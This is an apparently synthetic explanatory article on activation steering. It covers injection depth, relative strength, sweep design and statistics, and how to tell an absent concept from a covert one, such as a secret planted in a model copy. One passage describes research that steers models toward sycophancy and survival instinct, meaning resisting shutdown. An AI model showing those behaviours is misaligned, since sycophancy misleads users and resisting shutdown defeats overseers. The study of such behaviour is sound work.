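# Injection layer and strength in activation steering, and how to tell an absent concept from a covert one

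## How steering works, and what absent and covert mean

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state as it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. An experimenter picks a concept, such as joy or the city of Paris, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with it, and pushes the activity along that direction. Researchers have used the method to control tone, truthfulness and the refusal of harmful requests, and also to study models. If the concept appears in the text after the push, the model can evidently express that direction in words. If it doesn't appear, the cause is less clear. The model may lack the concept, it may have the concept but not show it, or the experimenter may have pushed in the wrong place or with the wrong strength.

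### The residual stream and the edit

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is the activation there, written h. A layer makes two additions, one from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately:

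h_mid = h + ATTN(LN(h))

h_next = h_mid + FFN(LN(h_mid))

LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector to a standard size before the block processes it. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by its output matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score, which is then converted into a probability of being the next token. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so anything added, including a steering vector, stays there unless a later layer adds its opposite. Because every block receives a normalised copy, a component's effect depends on its share of the whole stream rather than its absolute size.

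The usual steering vector is a difference in means. The experimenter runs two sets of texts through the model, one that shows the concept and one that does not, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts the second set's average from the first's: v = μ₊ − μ₋. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) used 500 generated responses that exhibit a concept such as joy, and 500 that exhibit its negation or that the model produced from an empty prompt.

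Subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced an unwanted difference by drawing about 90% of the example texts from a single cluster of topics. The mean-based vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction (1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one), and its score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. A steering vector is therefore only an estimate of a concept's direction, and a weak result may be due more to a poor estimate than to the model.

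The edit itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

The experimenter applies the steering vector at one layer, the injection layer, either at every token or only at the last one. The strength is α. Depth is the injection layer's number divided by the total number of layers, which makes models of different sizes comparable.

### One α, two doses

Suppose v has length 10 and α is 4, so the added vector has length 40. That is 40% of the activation's length at a layer where the activation has length 100, but 10% at a layer where it has length 400. An experimenter who compares the two layers with α fixed at 4 is steering more strongly at the first, and may attribute to the layer a difference caused by the strength. Experimenters can avoid this by using relative strength, ρ = α‖v‖/‖h‖, which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation it is added to.

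A fourfold gap is realistic. Each addition f to the stream h changes its squared length by 2⟨h, f⟩ + ‖f‖², so the stream lengthens unless f points clearly against h. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports roughly exponential growth with depth across the models it measured. At a modest 4.5% a layer, the length quadruples in about 32 layers. The raw lengths of steering vectors also vary from layer to layer, by more than a hundredfold in the experiments of *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026).

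Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how this can produce a false finding. In five Qwen3 models of increasing size, the same raw coefficient displaced from 12% to 27% of the activation, and the percentage did not follow model size. Yet larger models appeared steadily easier to steer when the experimenters used raw units, one fixed layer and one particular readout. The trend was no longer significant once they corrected any one of those choices, so the raw units contributed to the false finding but were not its only cause.

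Steering strength can reasonably be measured in more than one way. Xenos and colleagues set it as a fraction of each token's activation length and sweep it from 0 to 1. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* instead scales the push by how much the model's activations ordinarily vary along the steering direction, measured separately for each task. The two measures can differ. If activations vary very little along v, a push of 5% of the total length may still move them far outside their normal range.

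Even a well-measured α has two effects, because adding a vector both turns the activation towards the concept and lengthens it. If v is perpendicular to h, the activation turns by arctan ρ and its length grows by a factor of √(1 + ρ²). At ρ = 0.1 it turns 6 degrees and barely lengthens, at ρ = 0.4 it turns 22 degrees and lengthens by 8%, and at ρ = 1 it turns 45 degrees and lengthens by 41%. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models, using truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment as the concepts. They first found that these concepts are encoded in the activation's direction. Simple classifiers trained on activations rescaled to equal length did about as well as those trained on the raw activations, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance.

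Length still mattered for the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations to a fixed, large angle (a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, which in the right-angled case corresponds to a ρ of about 1) and varied only the length. Stretching the activation by 20% lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, and moved the concept scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They guess that a longer vector leaves room for the rest of the context. The next block normalises its input, so it receives the same thing at either length, and the stretch can only work by making the later layers' additions smaller in proportion. These results all come from one depth, 75%.

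### From too little to too much

Too weak a push leaves the text as it was, and too strong a push wrecks it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive what happens in between for a simplified model in which token scores depend linearly on the activation. Let M(z) be the log-odds of token z, meaning how much likelier z is after texts that show the concept than after texts that do not, on a logarithmic scale. Steering then multiplies the probability of each token by e^(αM(z)) and rescales so that the total is 1. It follows that

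d log p(z)/dα = M(z) − (the average of M under the current probabilities)

As α grows, probability shifts toward tokens with high M, and the average M rises. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average and falls once the average passes it, so most tokens become more likely at first and then less likely. Tokens outside the concept peak at a smaller α than tokens within it, and only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. The model's loss on ordinary text grows as ½α² times the variance of M, at least near α = 0. Steering therefore always increases the loss, but when α is small, halving it reduces the increase to a quarter.

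As the steering strength α goes to infinity in a real transformer, the prompt stops affecting the token scores. They approach LN(v)Wᵀ, which is the steering vector after layer normalization and multiplication by the output matrix. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", regardless of the prompt's topic. Strong enough steering will therefore produce concept words with very little contribution from the model's processing of the text, so counting those words as a success mostly measures the vector itself.

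The theory held up reasonably well in eleven models, from a one-layer network of 9 million parameters to models of 8 billion, and least well when the experimenters steered early layers. In a sweep, a series of trials over many layers and strengths, a concept's tokens can become far more probable and still never appear, because the model samples its text. A word whose probability rises from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand will probably be missing from a few hundred short completions. A sweep can also register a concept that isn't in the text. When a small Gemma model was steered towards "evil", the concept seemed to emerge at a low strength, but the early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad" that the judging model had wrongly accepted. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of that rise.

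Wu and colleagues instead find an inverted U, in which the effect peaks at low to intermediate relative strength and then declines. The two results need not conflict, because they measured different things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that makes no sense, so steering will still count as successful well after the text becomes incoherent. Wu and colleagues measured whether, for instance, words related to Paris became more likely relative to words related to Tokyo after neutral prompts. That difference shrinks again as the whole output distribution degrades.

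### Early and late layers

A vector injected at an early layer still has most of the network to pass through. The remaining layers can build on it, which may change how the model interprets the task. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) steers along a scale of thinking from plain recall to analysis. Injection at layers 5 and 10 could turn a plain answer into a procedural, analytical one, while at layers 15 and 20 the text tended to break down.

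The remaining layers can also undo the edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model towards happiness at a single layer and saw no change in behaviour. Classifiers detected the effect at the steered layer, but it had vanished a few layers later. When the experimenters steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output. In the single-layer case, the stream contained the concept, because steering had put it there, but the output showed no sign of it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) conjectures that in Llama-3.3-70B, injecting at 41% depth leaves more computation to process and perhaps correct the disturbance than injecting later would. The paper acknowledges choosing that layer after seeing which one gave clearer results.

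When a vector is injected late, few layers remain to act on it before the output matrix. The residual stream carries the added term αv to the end regardless of what those layers do with it. This fits the finding of Wu and colleagues that the best depth for raising a concept's own words was about 0.8 in every Qwen3 model they tuned. It also suggests that late injection succeeds in the shallower sense, by making particular words more likely.

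*Detecting the Disturbance*, a 2025 study of whether models can notice an injected vector, reports an exception in which late injections failed to influence the output. The paper gives two explanations. The likelier one seems to be that too little processing remains after the injection, since a model has to compute something from a disturbance to report it but hardly needs to do so to write "Paris". The other is that the network damps the disturbance over the following layers, but damping should weaken early injections more, since they pass through more layers.

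The effect of a given strength also depends on the layer. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures how well steering makes Llama-3.1-8B answer in a given language. A strength of 1 was enough at early layers, while the best value around layer 20 was 5. Strong steering badly damaged coherence at early layers but not at late ones, which is almost the reverse of the thinking-scale experiments, where the breakdown came at deep layers. The stream's growth in length would explain part of the language result, because the same α is a larger change relative to the stream at early layers. The tasks are also very different. The two findings are inconsistent with a general rule that either early or late layers are more fragile.

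Sometimes the obstacle to steering is local. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that trained steering vectors worked worse at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. It traced the loss at layer 24 to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A vector trained for the position just after that step worked about as well as one at layer 25. Token position also matters. *Line of Sight* (2025) steered the image tokens in a vision-language model and found that the effect weakened at deeper layers. Zeroing those tokens after layer 12 hardly changed the coherence of the answers. By that depth the model has already moved the information it needs elsewhere, so editing the image tokens has little effect on later computation.

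Steering seems to work best near the layer where the model, when prompted, finishes writing the concept into the residual stream. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how strongly a written instruction to adopt a character trait shifts activations at each layer. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier work had picked for steering was the last one where the instruction made a large new contribution, or the one right after it.

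Comparing layers is also difficult because experimenters usually extract the vector at the same layer where they inject it, as in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) and *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026). Moving from layer 10 to layer 20 therefore changes both the vector and where it is injected. If steering works poorly at layer 10, the concept may not have a clean direction there yet, or the direction may be fine and later layers may cancel it. Separating these explanations would require injecting the same vector at several layers, but a direction may not mean the same thing at different depths.

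### Four states a concept can be in

In steering, the experimenter supplies the concept. It is harder to tell what a model contains when nobody has steered it. Suppose a user asks about a drug dose, and their phrasing suggests they are a nurse. The concept "this person is a nurse" can relate to the model's answer in one of four ways.

| State | Reading the unsteered activations | Removing the concept's direction | Ordinary output |
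|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | Nothing to find | No change | No sign of it |
| Encoded but unused | Concept readable | No change | No sign of it |
| Used but unexpressed | Concept readable | Later processing or the answer changes | The concept itself does not show |
| Expressed | Concept readable | Concept fades from the text | Concept shows |

A concept is absent if it is not encoded, meaning that the activations carry no information about it in the situation tested. A concept is covert if it is encoded but does not show in the ordinary output, whether or not anything downstream depends on it. For example, if the answer gives more technical detail because of the inferred profession but never mentions nursing, the concept is used but unexpressed. The table entries describe ideal measurements, and real measurements miss things.

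The standard tool for reading activations is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from them. Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of a city named in the prompt, and these worked in every model they tested, up to 72 billion parameters. A probe that succeeds on texts it was not trained on shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Wu and colleagues also found single neurons that responded selectively to a concept but only degraded the text when forced on, while a direction spread over the whole activation did steer the model. A probe's failure is weaker evidence of absence than it may seem, because most probes are linear and would miss a concept encoded in some other form.

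The logit lens is cruder and needs no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a middle-layer activation h, giving LN(h)Wᵀ, which shows the words the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. The large-α limit above applies the same operation to v. The lens works well for concepts with their own word, but less well in early layers, where activations are not yet in a form the output matrix can decode.

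### What a model can represent and what is active now

In steering experiments, it is easy to confuse the claim that a model can represent X with the claim that X is already active in the conversation before any intervention. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, state that the approach assumes models represent the concepts being studied. They add that the example texts must activate the concept, or the vector will not capture it. The experimenter therefore builds the steering vector from situations where they have made the concept active, then injects it into a situation where the concept may not be active.

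Suppose a "nurse" vector, injected into the conversation about the drug dose, makes the model address the user as a colleague on the ward. The later layers can evidently use that direction, which is evidence of capacity. The result doesn't show whether the model had already inferred the user's profession, because the injection supplied the concept. The same result could occur in any row of the table. Wehner and colleagues describe steering as a way to verify that an identified representation has the expected influence on outputs, and a successful injection shows little more than that. At extreme strength it shows even less, because the words come from the vector itself. Success at moderate strength, in text that still answers the prompt, is better evidence that the model has the concept.

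To learn whether X is active now, an experimenter has to read the unsteered activations or remove something from them. Probes and the logit lens are ways to read them. To test by removal, the experimenter deletes the activation's component along the concept's direction, h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and checks whether the answer changes. Activations also share a common background, so setting the component to its average value over neutral texts is safer than setting it to zero. If other directions also encode part of the concept, some of it remains after the removal, and an unchanged answer proves little. Steering with a negative α is a worse substitute because it subtracts the same amount whether or not the concept was present. If the concept was absent, the subtraction pushes the activation towards the opposite concept, which may also change the answer.

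## How a sweep over depth and strength is designed and weighed

Experimenters rarely know in advance which layer and strength will work for a concept, so they sweep over a grid in which each cell pairs one layer with one strength. The operating window is the set of combinations where steering has its intended effect and the text stays coherent. If no cell falls in the window, the model may be unable to express the concept, but the grid's range may also have been too narrow or its spacing too coarse. A large grid can also produce an apparent success by chance, because it tests many cells. The grid's design largely determines how likely a sweep is to miss a real window or report a false one.

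### A full grid of 110 runs

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ran a full grid to find out how much of the grid was necessary. They steered three models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, towards five behaviours: sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), survival instinct (resisting shutdown), myopic reward (taking a small reward now over a larger one later), hallucination (going along with a false premise) and corrigibility (accepting correction). In the first experiment, every question had two possible answers, A and B, one of which showed the behaviour. In one question, for example, the model could choose a dollar for taking a quiz now or two dollars for taking it in a week.

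For each behaviour, Hundia and colleagues used 300 questions to compute steering vectors, one for each layer from 10 to 31. They tried each vector at strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, so each behaviour took 110 steered runs per model (22 layers × 5 strengths). They used a validation set of 50 other questions to choose the best strength at each layer and the best layer overall. They used a test set of another 50 questions only to measure the chosen settings.

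The separate test set matters because the best of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. Suppose steering has no effect and the model gives the target answer 70% of the time in every cell, with 50 questions per cell. Chance typically moves the measured rate by about 6.5 points in either direction, so the best of 110 independent cells will score around 85%. An experimenter who reports that score claims a 15-point effect that doesn't exist. On 50 new questions, the same cell will score 70% on average.

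In the real experiment, steering changed most behaviours substantially on the test questions. Gemma's share of short-sighted answers rose from 24% to 98%. Part of that increase came from the steered model choosing an answer more often, since the unsteered model sometimes gave neither letter and apparently began a disclaimer such as "As a language model".

A sweep can find the best layer only among those it tests. Hundia and colleagues left out layers below 10 and above 31 because earlier studies had found little effect there. But layer 31 is the last of Llama's 32 layers and only about three-quarters of the way through Gemma's 42. In Llama and Qwen, the best layers mostly lay between 11 and 18, close enough to the grid's lower edge that a better layer may lie below it.

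### Choosing layers by how well the examples separate

A full grid takes a lot of compute, and the experimenter has to repeat it for every behaviour and model. Hundia and colleagues therefore tested whether the separation index d′, which takes much less compute, could be used to pick the layers. This index measures how cleanly the two sets of example texts separate along the steering vector v. Earlier work had used it to predict how well steering would work for a whole dataset.

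To compute it, draw a line through the two sets' average activations and let μ be the midpoint between them. Each example activation a then gets a position on that line:

κ = 2 (a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

The scaling puts the average of the examples that show the behaviour at +1 and the average of the others at −1. If P₊ and P₋ are the positions of the two sets, then

d′ = |mean(P₊) − mean(P₋)| / √(½(var(P₊) + var(P₋)))

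The numerator is always 2, so d′ depends only on how widely the examples scatter around their averages. If both sets followed bell curves of equal width, a cut midway between the averages would misclassify about 16% of the examples at d′ = 2 and 0.6% at d′ = 5.

The experimenter already has these activations from building the vector, so computing d′ requires no further runs of the model. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes 5 runs instead of 110. Steering at each of the top three layers and keeping the one that does best on the validation set takes 15 runs. Hundia and colleagues found that, over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the top layer alone recovered a median of 83% of the best layer's gain over the unsteered model, and the top-three method recovered a median of 97%.

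Despite these medians, the top layer recovered less than two-thirds of the gain in 5 of the 15 combinations. For hallucination in Llama, it raised the rate from 36% to 48%, while another layer reached 80%. For sycophancy in Llama, it lowered the rate from 86% to 82%, but the percentage recovered means little there because even the best layer reached only 88%, a gain of one test question.

Hundia and colleagues then tested steering on free text. They instructed each model to show a behaviour or its opposite, collected the responses, and built steering vectors in three ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the steered text.

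| Activations used to build the vector | Highest d′ | Gain recovered by top layer (median) | Gain recovered by top three (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | up to 6.9 | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response, instruction present | 15.6 to 29.3 | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | up to 4.0 | 33% | 90% |

The examples separated most cleanly when the instruction was still in the prompt, but the layer with the highest d′ was then a worse guide to where steering works best than it was for vectors averaged over the response. A higher d′ in one set-up than in another therefore doesn't make it a more reliable guide there. d′ was least reliable for vectors built from the last token of the response. For three behaviours in Qwen, it was highest at layers 24 to 30, while the best layers for steering were between 14 and 18. An experimenter who chose the layer by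 d′ would have raised the hallucination score only from 0.13 to 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, and might have given up on a behaviour that reached 0.48 at another layer.

A low d′ does not show that a concept is absent. In the multiple-choice experiment, d′ never exceeded 1.9 for survival instinct, but steering still raised Qwen's rate from 48% to 80%. A high d′ also needs a check before it counts as evidence that the model encodes a concept, because it was computed on the same texts used to build the vector. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, even two random halves of one set of texts will separate somewhat. This probably matters little for ranking the layers of one model, but claiming that a concept is present would require computing d′ on texts that were not used to build the vector.

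### Filters for broken text

Strong steering can produce gibberish that still scores well when the model writes free text, a problem that a choice between A and B mostly avoids. When Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma towards corrigibility at layer 25 with α = 10, it got stuck repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" The judge gave this 0 out of 2 for fluency but +3 for corrigibility, on a scale from −5 to 5. They therefore accepted a cell only if more than 28 of its 32 responses were at least passably fluent. They expected nearby thresholds to reject much the same cells, because in most cells either very few responses or a large majority had broken down.

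At some layers, no strength passed the filter. This was most common for vectors built from the last token of the response, where it happened at eight of Llama's layers for myopic reward. The weakest strength in the grid was α = 1, which adds the full difference between the two averages, and a lower strength might have left the text intact. The results for these layers are therefore missing rather than negative, and recording them as zeros would wrongly count them as evidence that the concept is absent.

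Leaving out the filter also causes problems. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, built vectors automatically from questions that a model had answered correctly and incorrectly, and chose layer and strength by validation accuracy on the target task alone. The search selected strengths of up to 32 for sycophancy and up to 8 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 57 subjects, fell by an average of 21 and 13 points, respectively. When Cui and Chen limited the strength to 5, the average loss shrank to 9 points. Accuracy on the target task did not reveal this damage, because a model can keep choosing the desired letter while its other abilities deteriorate.

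The filter has to suit the task. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered eight personality tendencies and measured them by having the steered model fill in a questionnaire. The tendencies come from a contested psychological theory, which they use only as a set of labels. They discarded any setting at which fewer than 80% of runs produced a readable answer sheet. This catches a model that can no longer follow instructions, but a model that answers 3 to every statement would pass. Xenos and colleagues use a stricter filter on personality and emotion tasks, reporting the strongest expression of the concept among settings that score above 85 out of 100 for both fluency and keeping to the task.

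A strict coherence filter mostly removes strong settings, and it can remove every usable setting if the concept appears only once the text has begun to lose coherence. A lax filter lets in text that only looks like success. Xenos and colleagues repeat their comparison at several thresholds, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the threshold. Coherence judges also make mistakes, which are discussed in a later section.

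### Designs that cover less of the grid

Zai and colleagues split the sweep into two stages. They first scanned every available layer at seven strengths in each direction, with five runs per setting. They then chose one layer and scanned it at 15 strengths in each direction, with 30 runs per setting. For a model with 32 layers, this takes at most about 3,100 questionnaires, whereas running the second scan on every layer would take 28,800.

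Five runs give a noisy estimate, so one lucky run could make a layer look best. Zai and colleagues therefore looked for an unbroken block of layers with consistently large effects and picked a layer inside it. The blocks ran roughly from layer 5 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, 6 to 15 in Qwen3-8B and 9 to 16 in Gemma-3-4B.

The weakness of a two-stage design is that the second stage never revisits a layer the first stage rejected. Zai and colleagues measured strength relative to the activation's length, and their first scan jumped from 0.05 to 0.2, so it would have missed a layer that responds only around 0.1. In Llama, two of the eight tendencies scored highest at exactly 0.1. With only five runs per setting, the filter can also stop a scan by chance. If a setting truly yields a readable sheet 90% of the time, two or more of the five runs will still fail in about 8% of cases, which ends the scan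 in that direction.

Steering in both directions mattered because the unsteered models already scored high, often above 80 out of 100 in Llama. No tendency rose more than 10.8 points above its starting score, and most of the measured effect came from lowering the scores. With upward steering alone, several tendencies would have seemed barely responsive, when they had little room to rise.

Some sweeps cover the full grid but lose part of it in the plots. Cui and Chen searched layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32. In their detailed plots each layer shows its best accuracy at any strength, and each strength its best accuracy at any layer. Such plots suggest where to look, but they can't show whether the right strength depends on the layer. The accuracies in this example are hypothetical:

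| | Strength 1 | Strength 4 | Best at any strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Layer 20 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Best at any layer | 80% | 80% | |

Both plots would be flat at 80%, suggesting that any combination works, even though half the cells show no effect. The pattern is realistic, since the best strength also rose with depth in *CLaS-Bench*'s language-steering results. Cui and Chen recommend a middle layer and a strength of about 1 as defaults, but their grid has no strength between 1 and 4, so the best strength could be somewhat higher.

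Xenos and colleagues vary strength but keep depth fixed within each model, steering at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They sweep relative strength in steps of 0.1 and argue that this measure is comparable across layers and models.

A given strength means the same thing geometrically in each model, but the range of useful strengths still differs between models. In Zai and colleagues' experiments, the strengths that produced the highest and lowest scores reached 0.5 in Llama and 0.3 in Qwen, but never exceeded 0.05 in Gemma-3-4B. A grid with steps of 0.1 would have missed all of Gemma's best settings. A grid with sensible units can therefore still be too coarse, though this is no criticism of the results Xenos and colleagues report, because the two groups used different Gemma models and different tasks.

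The range of usable strengths can be narrow even within one model. Llama-3.1-8B can be steered towards the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 with a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into separately interpretable features. The model begins to mention the tower reliably only when the added vector is about half as long as a typical activation, and by then fluency has started to drop. Somewhat stronger steering produces strings of repeated letters. The right strength also varies with the prompt. When the user asks the model who it is, a coefficient of 8 is enough and 11 produces gibberish. When the user asks for business ideas, 8 has no obvious effect and 11 makes the model mention the tower. A single α for all prompts will therefore be too weak for some and too strong for others, and averaging over prompts can hide both problems.

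### Predicting layers from the logit lens

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to choose layers without a sweep. Billa tests five families of tasks with one-word answers: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. At each layer, Billa counts how often the lens ranks the right answer first among all words. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, this lens accuracy was zero for every family up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

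Billa then steered towards one chosen answer per family at every layer and measured how much its probability rose. For four families, the layer with the highest lens accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best effect. For geography it gave 0.1%, because lens accuracy peaked at layer 25 and steering worked best at layer 22. Two of the four successes are weakly supported, since the target answer was correct for only four prompts in the word-change family and three in the analogy family. Billa also added the raw difference vector at each layer, so differences between layers partly reflect differences in steering strength.

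The choice of layer could determine whether steering has any effect. When Billa steered Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris at layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, had no effect. Cui and Chen's advice to use the middle layers came from multiple-choice tests of bias, morality and alignment. Following it in Billa's factual test would have produced a null result.

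Lens accuracy also predicted which concepts would respond to steering at all. Across 24 families with two possible answers each, the correlation between the highest lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Some of that correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are near zero. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two models and stayed at 0.84 or above in the other three. Pronouns were one exception. The lens recovered the right pronoun half the time, but steering towards "she" had almost no effect because the word already had a probability of about 40%.

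From these results, Billa distinguishes three situations at a given layer: the concept is missing, present but not aligned with the output words, or present and aligned. Difference-in-means steering works only on aligned concepts. To detect unaligned ones, Billa trained a small neural network to correct the activation before the output matrix is applied. If even that network fails, Billa concludes that no steering method can work at that layer. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a larger network or more examples might still find the concept.

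For ordinary steering, lens accuracy saves time when a single word names the concept. It doesn't apply to behaviours such as sycophancy, as Hundia and colleagues point out, but d′ does, since it needs only two contrasting sets of texts. Using lens accuracy to narrow a search for covert concepts is also risky. It tends to be highest at layers where the concept is close to becoming output, so a sweep guided by it will skip layers where the concept is present in another form. An empty result is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is absent from those layers.

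### One hit among many cells

Suppose, hypothetically, that a concept is absent and each of 110 cells has a 1% chance of showing an effect by accident. If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹¹⁰, or 67%. A single positive cell is therefore about what an experimenter should expect when the concept is absent. Cutting the grid to 15 cells reduces the chance of a false alarm to 14%, and cutting it to 5 cells reduces it to 5%. A shortlist based on d′ therefore reduces both the risk of false alarms and the amount of computation, provided the experimenter draws it up before seeing any steering results.

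In practice, results are correlated across cells. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, and every cell usually gets the same prompts and judge, so a lucky result in one cell tends to come with lucky results nearby. If all 110 cells were perfectly correlated, the chance of any false alarm in the sweep would be 1%, the same as for a single test. If they behaved like 22 independent tests, one per layer, it would be 20%. The average is 1.1 false alarms per sweep regardless of correlation, but correlation concentrates them in fewer sweeps, so a sweep with one false alarm often has several in neighbouring cells.

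This limits the protection from looking for a block of good layers, as Zai and colleagues do. Their approach guards well against one lucky run, but much less well against errors that neighbouring cells share, caused, for example, by a judge that accepts the wrong words or prompts that happen to favour the concept.

The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the 110 cells, which gives a threshold of about 0.05% per cell. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however the cells are correlated. When the correlation is strong, the threshold is stricter than necessary and the sweep will miss real effects. A better calibrated method is to repeat the whole sweep with many matched random directions, vectors that carry no concept but disturb the activation equally, and record the best cell each time. The concept counts as found only if its best cell scores higher than the best cells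 of 95% of the random sweeps. This method doesn't require estimating the correlations, because the random sweeps have the same ones as the real sweep.

An experimenter can also choose one cell on the validation set and test it once on fresh data, as Hundia and colleagues do. The number of cells searched then no longer matters, but with only 50 test questions, noise can easily hide a true shift of 10 points. Cui and Chen repeat the procedure 15 times for each task, reshuffling the data and choosing the layer and strength again each time. This tests the search as well as the settings it picks. However, the 15 trials provide less evidence than 15 separate datasets would, because they draw on the same questions.

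Some published numbers lack this protection. Xenos and colleagues cross-validate the other settings of their method but take the strength with the highest score. Zai and colleagues choose the strengths with the highest and lowest scores and report those scores. The difference between a maximum and a minimum is positive even for pure noise. Zai and colleagues' smallest effects, around 10 points, are therefore less reliable than their largest, which are above 50.

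### What an empty or a positive grid is worth

The value of a result depends on two error rates of the sweep as a whole. Sensitivity, s, is the share of covert concepts that it finds. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of absent concepts for which it still reports an effect. If π is the probability, before the sweep, that the concept is covert and not absent, Bayes' rule gives

P(covert | empty) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

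P(covert | positive) = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

With a hypothetical prior of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the results are:

| Sensitivity | Probability of covert after an empty grid | Probability of covert after a positive grid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 87% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 20% | 27% | 63% |

In the first row, 1,000 concepts would include 300 covert and 700 absent ones. A sweep with 80% sensitivity misses 60 of the covert concepts and correctly comes up empty for 665 of the absent ones, so 60 of its 725 empty results, or 8%, come from covert concepts. A sweep with 20% sensitivity misses 240 covert concepts, so an empty result barely lowers the initial 30% probability that a concept is covert.

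A positive result depends more on the false-alarm rate, f. If the experimenter doesn't correct for testing many cells and f is 67%, even a sweep that never misses a covert concept raises the probability that one is present only from 30% to 39%.

The false-positive rate in this calculation includes more than statistical noise. A plain injection supplies the concept itself, as with the "nurse" vector, so the sweep is positive about equally often for covert and absent concepts, and the probability stays near 30% however clear the effect is. A rate of 5% is plausible only if the outcome depends on something the model already holds. For example, a general push towards disclosure could make the model state a secret word that was not in the vector.

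### Planted and natural concepts

Measuring a sweep's sensitivity requires positive controls, which are concepts the experimenter knows are present. Experimenters usually plant these, for instance by training a copy of the model to keep a secret or by putting a fact in the prompt with an instruction not to mention it. Someone who doesn't know which copies have a secret then runs the sweep on all of them. The copies without a secret show how often the sweep raises a false alarm.

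A handful of planted concepts is too few to measure a sweep's sensitivity precisely. If the sweep finds 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%. With the prior and false-positive rate above, the probability of a covert concept after an empty sweep could then be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Showing with similar confidence that the false-positive rate is below about 5% requires testing about 60 absent concepts without a false positive.

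Even a precise figure may not carry over to natural concepts, which the model acquired in ordinary training. An explicit instruction leaves an unusually clear trace, so a fact planted by instruction may be far easier to find than one the model inferred from a passing remark. Hundia and colleagues measured a d′ of at least 15.6 in every model while the instruction was in the prompt, but never more than 6.9 when they removed it and averaged over the response.

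The experimenter also knows what they planted and can build a good vector for it. Because Xenos and colleagues had skewed the topics of their example texts themselves, they knew which topic direction to delete. Deleting it brought the steering score back up to 0.583, slightly above the score with balanced topics. With a natural concept, nobody knows exactly which unwanted direction to delete.

Concepts also differ in the layers where they can be found. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa's trained network could recover the next item of a sequence at layer 1, but the logit lens found it only from layer 19. For word changes, the two methods first succeeded within a layer of each other. A grid that works for one kind of planted fact may therefore miss the right layers for another kind of concept. Ordinary training may also have led later layers to keep a natural concept out of the answer, and those layers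 might cancel an injected vector too. This may not happen with a freshly planted fact.

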